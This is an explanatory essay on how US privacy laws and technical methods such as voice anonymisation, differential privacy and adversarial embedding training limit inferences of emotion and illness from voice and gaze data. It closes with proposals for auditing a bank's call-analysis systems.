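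These are allegations, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that the template exists. According to its privacy policy, Walmart collects "biometric information such as voiceprints" when customers request service. This gives the allegations some support but doesn't show that Walmart collected voiceprints on these calls. Another customer, Amber Smith, has made similar claims about three calls, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1622*.

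The plaintiffs would have a weak case under BIPA if they could prove only that the software tracked callers' emotions. Many callers would probably mind that tracking more than anything else in the complaint, but it matters legally only if the software also produced something that could identify them.

Two people sued Otter.ai, which makes meeting-transcription software, under BIPA in August 2025, alleging that it collected the voiceprints of people in video conferences without written consent (Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025)). A later combined complaint alleges that Otter's assistant joins meetings automatically and uses voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings, and that the company trains AI on the recordings (ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026)). In its privacy policy, Otter tells customers to get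 consent from the other participants, but the plaintiffs argue that few participants ever see it.

In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the BIPA claims and the main wiretapping claims against Otter.ai proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. Several plaintiffs had also failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The surviving claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true, but the ruling does not establish those facts.

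The wiretapping claims against Otter could matter more than BIPA for companies that outsource voice analysis. California's Invasion of Privacy Act restricts recording or listening in on a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Otter argued that it was a tool of the customer who hosted the meeting. The court found it plausible that Otter was an outside eavesdropper, because it allegedly kept the conversations to develop its own products (Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026)).

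Judge Illston went further in a 2025 case about software that takes pizza orders by phone. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), the judge adopted the "capability" approach, which depends on whether the supplier could use the conversation for its own purposes. As with voiceprints, the company's ability counts even if it never uses it.

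Some plaintiffs are suing over products they never used. Yelovets reports in *When a voice becomes data* that Illinois voice professionals filed nine related suits in May 2026, alleging that developers had derived voiceprints from public recordings to build AI systems. The allegations are unproven, but if the claims succeed, developers who train speech models on podcasts or videos may need a written release from every identifiable speaker in Illinois, which would be very hard to obtain.

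### Washington's law reaches the inference

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects "consumer health data", meaning personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition expressly includes information that a company derives from non-health data to associate a person with a health condition, and it mentions "inferred" data and machine learning. A depression score computed from an ordinary phone call fits this definition well.

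The state attorney general's guidance on the Act gives an example much like the Target case. A record that someone bought toiletries isn't health data in itself, but a "pregnancy prediction score" that a shop calculates from such purchases is. A wrong score should count too, since the Act covers data that a company uses to associate someone with a condition, and the company still uses a wrong score that way.

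The Act also lists vital signs, so it can cover a pulse reading from a fitness watch even if no one has inferred an illness from it. Its definition of biometric data includes voice recordings from which software can extract an identifying template. The Act doesn't list emotions, so it probably doesn't cover an agitation score unless the company treats the score as a sign of poor mental health.

A company needs consent to collect consumer health data unless it needs the data to provide something the person asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation, valid for one year, to sell them. Under the Act, accepting general terms of use is not consent, so the argument that won Meta's case in California would fail.

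Both the attorney general and individuals can sue. But individuals must use the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their business or property, and the Act sets no fixed damages like BIPA's $1,000. Someone who merely learns that a shop scored them for depression may have no such injury, so private suits are a weaker threat than in Illinois.

### California treats a profile as personal data

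The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone, such as a profile of their psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them internally. A Californian could therefore ask a retailer for both the agitation score and the depression score.

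However, California mostly lets people act after a business has collected their data, by asking to see or delete it, whereas Illinois and Washington generally require businesses to get permission first. Californians can also tell a business to use sensitive data, such as health information, only for certain purposes, but this right applies only if the business uses the data to infer characteristics about someone. California thus regulates inferences more than raw signals, but people are likely to use their rights only if they know or suspect that a business has profiled them.

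An older California statute directly restricts inferring from someone's voice whether they are telling the truth. It requires the person's express written consent before anyone uses a system that examines "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to make that judgment. This could cover fraud software that treats a nervous voice as a sign of lying, but it would not cover software that only estimates agitation or depression.

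### Brain data and the body's other signals

Several states have added protections for neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. Depending on their wording, these laws may also cover headset and watch data on the pupils, sweat and heartbeat, which the nervous system controls.

California's definition of neural data covers activity in the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nerves, but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". Montana's law excludes the physical effects of neural activity, and gives pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate as examples. Connecticut's definition, in force since July 2026, covers only the central nervous system. A headset's estimate of attention from pupil size is therefore outside Montana's and Connecticut's definitions, and probably outside California's.

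Colorado's definition is the least clear. It covers measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity and doesn't exclude inferred information, so it might include readings from a skin-conductance sensor. But Colorado protects neural data as a kind of "biological data", which the law limits to data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. A stress score wouldn't normally meet that condition.

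None of these definitions covers depression inferred from a voice. They depend on which device took the measurement, although a mental state inferred from a phone call can be just as private as one inferred from a brain scan. Colorado's general privacy rules handle this better because they treat an inference about someone's health as sensitive whatever data it came from.

### Where Texas and HIPAA stop

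Texas's biometric law, like BIPA, lists voiceprints as an identifier. A company must inform people and get their consent, though not necessarily in writing, before it captures an identifier for a commercial purpose. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, but the total can be large. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims over facial recognition, according to *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit filed by the plaintiffs' law firm Loevy.

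The Texas law covers identifiers and doesn't mention conclusions about mood or health. Since January 2026 it has also exempted using biometric identifiers to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. A developer could therefore rely on the exemption to train a depression detector on Texans' voiceprints, but voice professionals argue in their lawsuits that BIPA forbids similar training in Illinois.

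HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers inferred illnesses only when certain organizations hold the data. It binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors who handle data for them. HIPAA protects the score if a clinic runs Kintsugi's model on a patient's voice, but usually not if a shop, an employer or an app company runs the same model on the same person.

HIPAA also gives patients less control inside the clinic than they may expect. It lets providers use patients' information for treatment without asking each time, so it wouldn't normally require consent for software that listens in the background of an appointment. BIPA doesn't require consent either, because it excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting. A patient can therefore have less say over a voiceprint at a clinic than at a supermarket, though the clinic must keep the information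 confidential.

### Comparing the laws

| Law | Signals covered | Inferred mood or illness | Consent rule | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: BIPA | Voiceprints, fingerprints, scans of the eye, hand or face | Only through underlying data that could identify the person | Written release before collection | Individuals |
| Texas: biometric law | Almost the same list | Not covered | Notice and consent before capture | Attorney general |
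| Washington: My Health My Data Act | Any personal data that indicates health, and biometric data | Illness; mood only if it indicates health | Consent unless needed for a requested service | Attorney general and individuals |
| California: Consumer Privacy Act | Any personal information | Both, if part of a profile | Mostly rights to see, delete or limit afterwards | State authorities; individuals only after a breach |
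| Neural-data laws | Measurements of the nervous system | Not if inferred from a voice | Varies by state | State authorities |
| HIPAA | Patient data held by insurers, providers and their contractors | Both, if part of a patient's record | None needed for treatment | Federal health department |

Federal law leaves most of these differences among state laws in place. HIPAA allows states to pass stricter patient-privacy laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, but an order cannot repeal a statute, and most state biometric and health-data laws regulate data whether or not a company uses AI. Congress could override them with a national privacy law, and members have proposed several bills that would do so. Courts were still letting BIPA claims proceed in August 2026.

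### The bank is the exception

If the caller in the running example phoned a shop in Illinois, the shop would need a written release to make a voiceprint. It might also need one for the agitation and depression scores, depending on the software. A shop in Washington would need consent for the depression score whatever software it used.

But the caller phoned a bank, and BIPA does not apply "in any manner" to financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, so the bank can make all three inferences in Illinois without a release. The exemption extends to affiliates of financial institutions, and in November 2026 Meta asked a court to dismiss a case about facial data partly because it has a financial services subsidiary (Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*). If courts accept this argument, other large technology companies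 with payment businesses could also use it.

The other states also have exemptions that cover banks. Texas exempts voiceprints that financial institutions keep. Washington and California exempt data that the federal financial law governs, which probably includes most of what a bank records about a customer's loan. A caller's partner who speaks in the background may not be a customer, so Washington's law might protect the partner's voice better than the caller's.

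The federal law that takes the place of these protections mainly regulates the sharing of customer data. Banks must explain their privacy practices and let customers opt out of some disclosures to outside companies, but the law doesn't stop a bank from estimating a customer's mood or health for its own use. It also lets states give customers more protection, so states don't have to exempt banks.

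The caller still has two possible arguments. If the bank sends live calls to an outside company for scoring, a Californian could try a wiretapping claim like the one against Otter. The caller could also cite the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which, with some exceptions, bars lenders from obtaining or using medical information when deciding whether someone qualifies for credit. The act's definition of medical information includes information about mental health "derived from" the consumer. A depression score computed from the caller's voice seems to fit that definition, but the bank could reply that a statistical guess isn't medical information. Even if the caller won, the ban would apply only to credit decisions, and the bank could still use the score to decide how its staff should speak to them.

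## Can the inference itself be limited, rather than the collection?

The bank has good reasons to record calls, so a law banning the recordings would be a heavy burden on it. Engineers and lawyers have therefore looked for ways to let a company use a signal for one purpose without inferring anything else from it. The technical methods remove information before the company can analyse it, while the legal proposals restrict what the company may conclude from the information or do with the conclusion.

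### Processing on the device

A phone can turn speech into text and send only the text, much as Tobii's software sends an app only a notice that the user's gaze has entered a chosen area. The company that receives the data never gets the pitch, the pauses or the pupil size, so it can't analyse them years later with a better model. An attacker who intercepts the text can't recover the sound from it, even if they know how the phone works.

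One drawback is that the bank has no recording if it later disagrees with the customer about what either of them said. The words can also still be used for inference, as in the insurance study, where part of the model that predicted depression worked from a transcript. As with a headset, the user still has to trust the maker of the device.

Sending an embedding from a device protects the speaker much less than sending text. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* showed in tests that a classifier can still identify the speaker from the embedding. A company could therefore truthfully promise that no audio leaves the phone and still receive enough information to recognise the phone's owner.

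### Disguising the voice

Voice anonymisation makes a recording sound like someone else while keeping the words. Researchers compare methods in a contest series called the VoicePrivacy Challenge. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2024 round, for which 13 teams submitted 36 systems.

The contest assumes an attacker who has the anonymisation software and some recordings of each speaker. The attacker runs those recordings through the software, trains a recogniser on similarly altered speech and looks for matches. A higher equal error rate means better privacy, and at 50% the attacker can only guess. The table shows three of the systems. The last column averages the results for four emotions, so guessing would give 25%.

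| Speech | Attacker's equal error rate | Words transcribed wrongly | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Transcribed, then read by a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.75% | 31% |
| Random mix of that method and voice conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Voice conversion that also copies the emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

Going through a transcript hides the speaker almost perfectly because only the words survive, but it also removes most of the emotion.

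These error rates overstated the protection. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), 11 teams attacked seven of the anonymisation systems. The best attackers lowered the error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, mostly by adapting an existing speaker recogniser to anonymised speech. The strongest anonymisation systems still kept the rate above 25%, which is moderate protection. Some people's voices may also remain easy to recognise even when the average error rate is high.

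A live call needs an anonymisation system that can process speech before the speaker finishes the sentence. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents one with a half-second delay. An attacker trained on ordinary speech had an error rate of 48.75% against it, but one trained on anonymised speech had 32.28%. For an earlier live system, the same change in training cut the error rate from 47.19% to 15.92%. A supplier that tests its product only against an attacker trained on ordinary speech can therefore make weak protection look nearly perfect.

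The 2026 contest uses an even stronger attacker. It is first trained on about 9,000 hours of speech that software has already converted to other voices, according to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues. Against this attacker, LiveAnon's error rate was 17.99%, though Kim and colleagues warn against directly comparing figures from the two contests. LiveAnon also raised the share of wrongly transcribed words from 1.8% to 4.3%. The team measured its speed on a powerful graphics card, so it may not run on an ordinary phone.

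### Why an anonymous voice can still sound ill

An anonymiser succeeds when an attacker can't tell which person is speaking. Many people are depressed or angry, so a system can preserve signs of either and still hide the speaker's identity well. The 2024 contest required teams to preserve emotion, and the organisers gave call centres that use outside speech analytics as an example. A bank could therefore buy one of the best systems and still score its callers for agitation.

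Some researchers also deliberately preserve signs of illness when they anonymise speech, so that hospitals can share recordings. In *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries several ways of altering speech and keeps one that suits the disease. They required an equal error rate of at least 20% in recognising the speaker, and a loss of less than three percentage points in the balanced accuracy of disease classification. The system met both conditions on all 14 tasks, which included depression, suicide risk and Parkinson's disease, while the best single method met them on eight. An attacker trained on anonymised speech had an average error rate of 33.8%. Two of the depression tests had only 52 and 118 participants, but *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025)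 also reports that suicide risk can be detected from anonymised speech with accuracy comparable to that on the original.

Reading a transcript in a synthetic voice removed more of the medical information. It reduced detection of voice disorders almost to chance, and it significantly worsened detection of depression when everyone had read the same text aloud. Cui and colleagues explain that this method resets the rhythm and melody of speech. When people speak freely, though, their choice of words may still reveal depression, because the synthetic voice repeats those words.

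Gender and accent can also survive anonymisation. *VoxGuard* (2025) tested two ways of inferring them from anonymised speech. Measuring the similarity between embeddings did no better than chance, but classifiers trained for the task separated both attributes almost perfectly.

Anonymisation does little to protect the bank's customer, because the bank knows from the account number who is calling. It is more useful when the bank sends recordings to an outside developer, although a profile of inferred attributes could still narrow down who the speaker is.

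### Adding noise to gaze data

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person's data. Suppose a headset maker wants to know how many players looked at an advertisement for debt advice. Each headset reports the true answer with probability three quarters and the opposite answer otherwise.

If 500 of 10,000 players looked at it, the maker can expect 375 true "yes" reports and 2,375 false ones. Because it knows how often the headsets report falsely, it can estimate from the total of 2,750 that about 500 players looked, typically with an error of about 90. But if one player's headset reports "yes", the chance that this player looked is only 13.6% (375 / 2,750).

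In general, a method M satisfies this form of differential privacy if, for any two true answers x and x′ and any report y,

P(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = y)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. In the example, a "yes" is at most three times as likely from a player who looked as from one who didn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, but it weakens with each repeated report. Ten reports on the same question, each with fresh noise, could change the odds by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. An eye tracker takes many readings every second, so a maker that adds noise to each one must also limit the total ε.

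Steil and Huang (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, tested adding random noise to gaze data from 20 people. The noise prevented re-identification and hid their gender, but still let software tell what kind of document someone was reading. This is encouraging, but the sample was small.

Other methods offer narrower protection. K-anonymity makes each record identical to at least k − 1 others. According to *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality*, it reduced re-identification to chance in one study and left the data reasonably useful. But if everyone in a group of matching records has the same illness, the records still reveal it. The survey also describes adding simple random noise, which greatly reduced re-identification with little effect on predicting where people would look next. This method offers no formal privacy guarantee, and an attacker who averages 100 readings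 with independent noise reduces the noise tenfold. Averaging could recover the fixed angle between a person's line of sight and the direction of the eyeball, which probably helped identify users in the large headset study.

Adding noise to gaze data works better for statistics than for controlling an interface, because a gaze-controlled menu depends on where the user is looking at that moment. A headset can use the exact gaze data internally and add noise only to what it sends to others.

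### Removing one attribute from an embedding

A developer can also train a network to leave an attribute out of its embeddings. One part of the system produces the embedding, another uses it for the intended task, and a third, called the adversary, tries to predict the unwanted attribute. The developer trains the first part to minimise

L = L_task − λ × L_adversary

where each L on the right measures how badly that part does its job, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight the developer gives to confusing the adversary. The adversary keeps learning too, so the embedding has to keep improving to defeat it.

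Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020) used adversarial training to conceal speakers' sex in voice embeddings that could still be used to verify who was speaking (*Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*). A bank might use this for voice logins that reveal less about its customers.

Confusing one adversary doesn't prove that the attribute is gone. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports that new attackers trained on the finished embeddings could still recover race, gender and age to some extent. The experiments used text, but the same weakness could affect voice, so a fair test needs attackers that played no part in the original training.

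Removal can also destroy the information a company wants to keep. *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice anonymiser with a word error rate of 2.53%. Adding a speaker-recognition adversary during training raised that rate to at least 60%, although the adversary made up less than a tenth of the training objective. This was one design, and others may do better.

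Signs of depression would be hard to remove from a login voiceprint because they overlap with the features that identify a speaker, as Dumpala and colleagues found. The developer would also need recordings labelled for depression, and signs of other illnesses would remain in the voiceprint. Even if the removal worked, a bank that still had the audio could compute a new embedding and infer depression from that.

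### A right to reasonable inferences

The technical limits work only if the company chooses them or the law requires them. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data a company collects but very little over how the company evaluates them. They propose a new right against "high-risk inferences" and give two conditions for calling an inference high-risk. The first is that it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. The second is that it is hard to verify and a company uses it for an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan. They leave open whether the law should require both conditions.

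Before using such an inference on a large scale, the company would have to justify

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision, and
- why the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The company could still experiment before large-scale use, since otherwise it could not gather evidence of reliability. It would also have to disclose whether it relied on proxies for sensitive attributes. A former German law on credit scoring offers a precedent. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and it prohibited scores based only on someone's address.

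People could then challenge the result. If the bank wrongly infers that a customer rents their home, the customer can prove ownership and expect a correction. A prediction that the customer will default within five years can't be disproved today, but the customer could object that the data were irrelevant or incomplete and supply more. Wachter and Mittelstadt want to give people a way to persuade the company, but the company would not have to change its decision.

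The bank's depression score would count as high-risk because it invades privacy. The bank would struggle to explain why a call about a late payment is an acceptable basis for the score, and most of the score's flags would probably be wrong. But a healthy customer might have to discuss their mental health with the bank to challenge a false score. The duty to justify the score beforehand would therefore protect customers better than the chance to challenge it afterwards.

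### The people behind the model

An individual right also does little about how the company built its model. In 2022 the American legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman described an "inference economy" in which organisations use some people's data to make predictions about others, as Barocas and Nissenbaum had warned. She argues that the law should govern the relationships between the organisations that collect data, those that process it, and the people affected, as well as give each person control over their own data.

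Wachter and Mittelstadt see a similar gap. A company can build a profile from anonymous data or other people's data, and the person it will affect has few rights until the company applies the profile to them. A regulator could step in earlier, for instance by inspecting a depression model before a bank buys it.

### Bans by use and duties of loyalty

Lawmakers could also forbid particular uses of an inference, such as a bank setting a customer's credit limit based on an inferred illness, whatever data the inference came from. The EU already restricts inferences by setting, since it bans inferring emotions at work. A ban is easier to understand than a general standard of reasonableness, and the customer doesn't have to prove that the score was inaccurate. But a ban on using the score in lending would still let the bank compute it and use it to decide whom to chase for payment first.

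The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty, under which companies that people trust with their data should not use that data against those people's best interests. This is broader than a list of banned uses because it could cover harmful uses that no legislator thought of, such as phoning depressed customers when they are least able to resist a payment demand. It would be harder to apply to a refused loan, because the bank could argue that the refusal saved the customer from more debt, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

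The law can forbid a bank to run a model on millions of calls and store what it infers about the callers, without restricting what anyone thinks. Some people might object to any limit on inferences, based on a principle discussed in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that someone who waives privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. This is plausible in ordinary life, since a friend who hears a trembling voice can hardly avoid drawing a conclusion. It is less plausible for the bank, because callers can't foresee what its model will infer.

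### Three practical objections

All of these proposals are easy to evade if nobody knows that an inference exists. A customer can't challenge a secret score. But if the law requires a written justification, the lack of one is itself a violation, and an inspector can prove it without showing that any customer was harmed. The bank may call its model a trade secret, but it could still show the model to a regulator in confidence. Enforcement would still depend on regulators having the staff to inspect and on employees being willing to report a hidden system.

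A duty to prove accuracy could also lead companies to collect more sensitive data. Suppose the bank had to measure, to within five percentage points, what share of depressed men its tool detects. If the true share is about 70%, it would need to test about 320 depressed men. If 5% of its male customers are depressed, it would have to question roughly 6,400 men about their mental health to find them, and then do the same for women and other groups. An independent laboratory could run the test on volunteers instead. The bank should also have to show that the inference is acceptable before anyone collects data to prove its accuracy, because even a perfectly accurate depression score could be unacceptable.

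A ban on all health inferences from incidental signals would harm people who benefit from them. A doctor might miss an early sign of Parkinson's disease. Speech recognition for people with slurred speech might have to stop adapting to their condition, and a car might no longer warn a driver whose eyelids are drooping. Lawmakers could avoid much of this harm by allowing inferences that serve the person directly, as when a patient asks for a test. The car could sound its alarm and delete the video without sending anything to an insurer. Some benefits would still be lost. For example, a bank's software might occasionally have found an illness nobody else had noticed.

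### Transcription without a depression score

One workable combination for the bank is to transcribe calls on its own servers, using software that keeps no embeddings, and to show staff who improve the service only the transcripts. The recordings go into a locked archive, which employees can open only for a specific dispute and which deletes each file after the complaint deadline. Customers who want a voice login keep the voiceprint on their own phones.

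These measures alone would not prevent a depression score, because an employee could paste a transcript into a language model and ask for one. Even if that model refused, another might not. The law therefore also needs to ban the bank from inferring customers' health from the sound or words of a call, and from buying such a score from someone else. The bank could still record an illness that a customer mentions, in order to arrange help the customer asked for. A ban alone would also be weak, because anyone with access to the recordings could secretly break it.

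An auditor would have to inspect more than the bank's privacy policy. The most useful evidence would be

- a list of every model that receives calls or transcripts, including those run by contractors,
- the logs of who opened the archive and what instructions staff sent to language models,
- every field in the customer database that a model fills in, whatever its name, and
- the rules that turn those fields into offers, refusals or phone calls.

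If the bank holds embeddings, the auditor should also test what they reveal. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* defines the leakage of an attribute S through an embedding Z as I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), which is how much seeing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the attribute. If half of the callers are women, the uncertainty about a caller's gender is one bit. If a classifier can predict gender from the embedding with 99% accuracy for both groups, 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain after its prediction, so the embedding leaks at least 0.92 bits.

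The same measure can understate the risk of revealing a rare illness. The depression test from the opening section reveals only about 0.03 bits per caller, because most callers are healthy and the test is often wrong, yet it more than doubles the estimated probability of depression for everyone it flags. The auditor should also report how often the test flags each group. If one classifier finds nothing, the auditor should try others, because a better one may succeed, as the *VoxGuard* experiments showed.

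Test calls could reveal a system the bank left off its list. Actors would phone with the same script and similar accounts, some in a lively voice and some in a flat one, and the auditor would compare how the bank treated them. If the bank refused 10% of the lively callers and 15% of the flat ones, the auditor would need about 700 calls in each voice for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employee reacting to the voice might also have caused the difference, so the auditor would have to go back to the logs to see whether software was involved.
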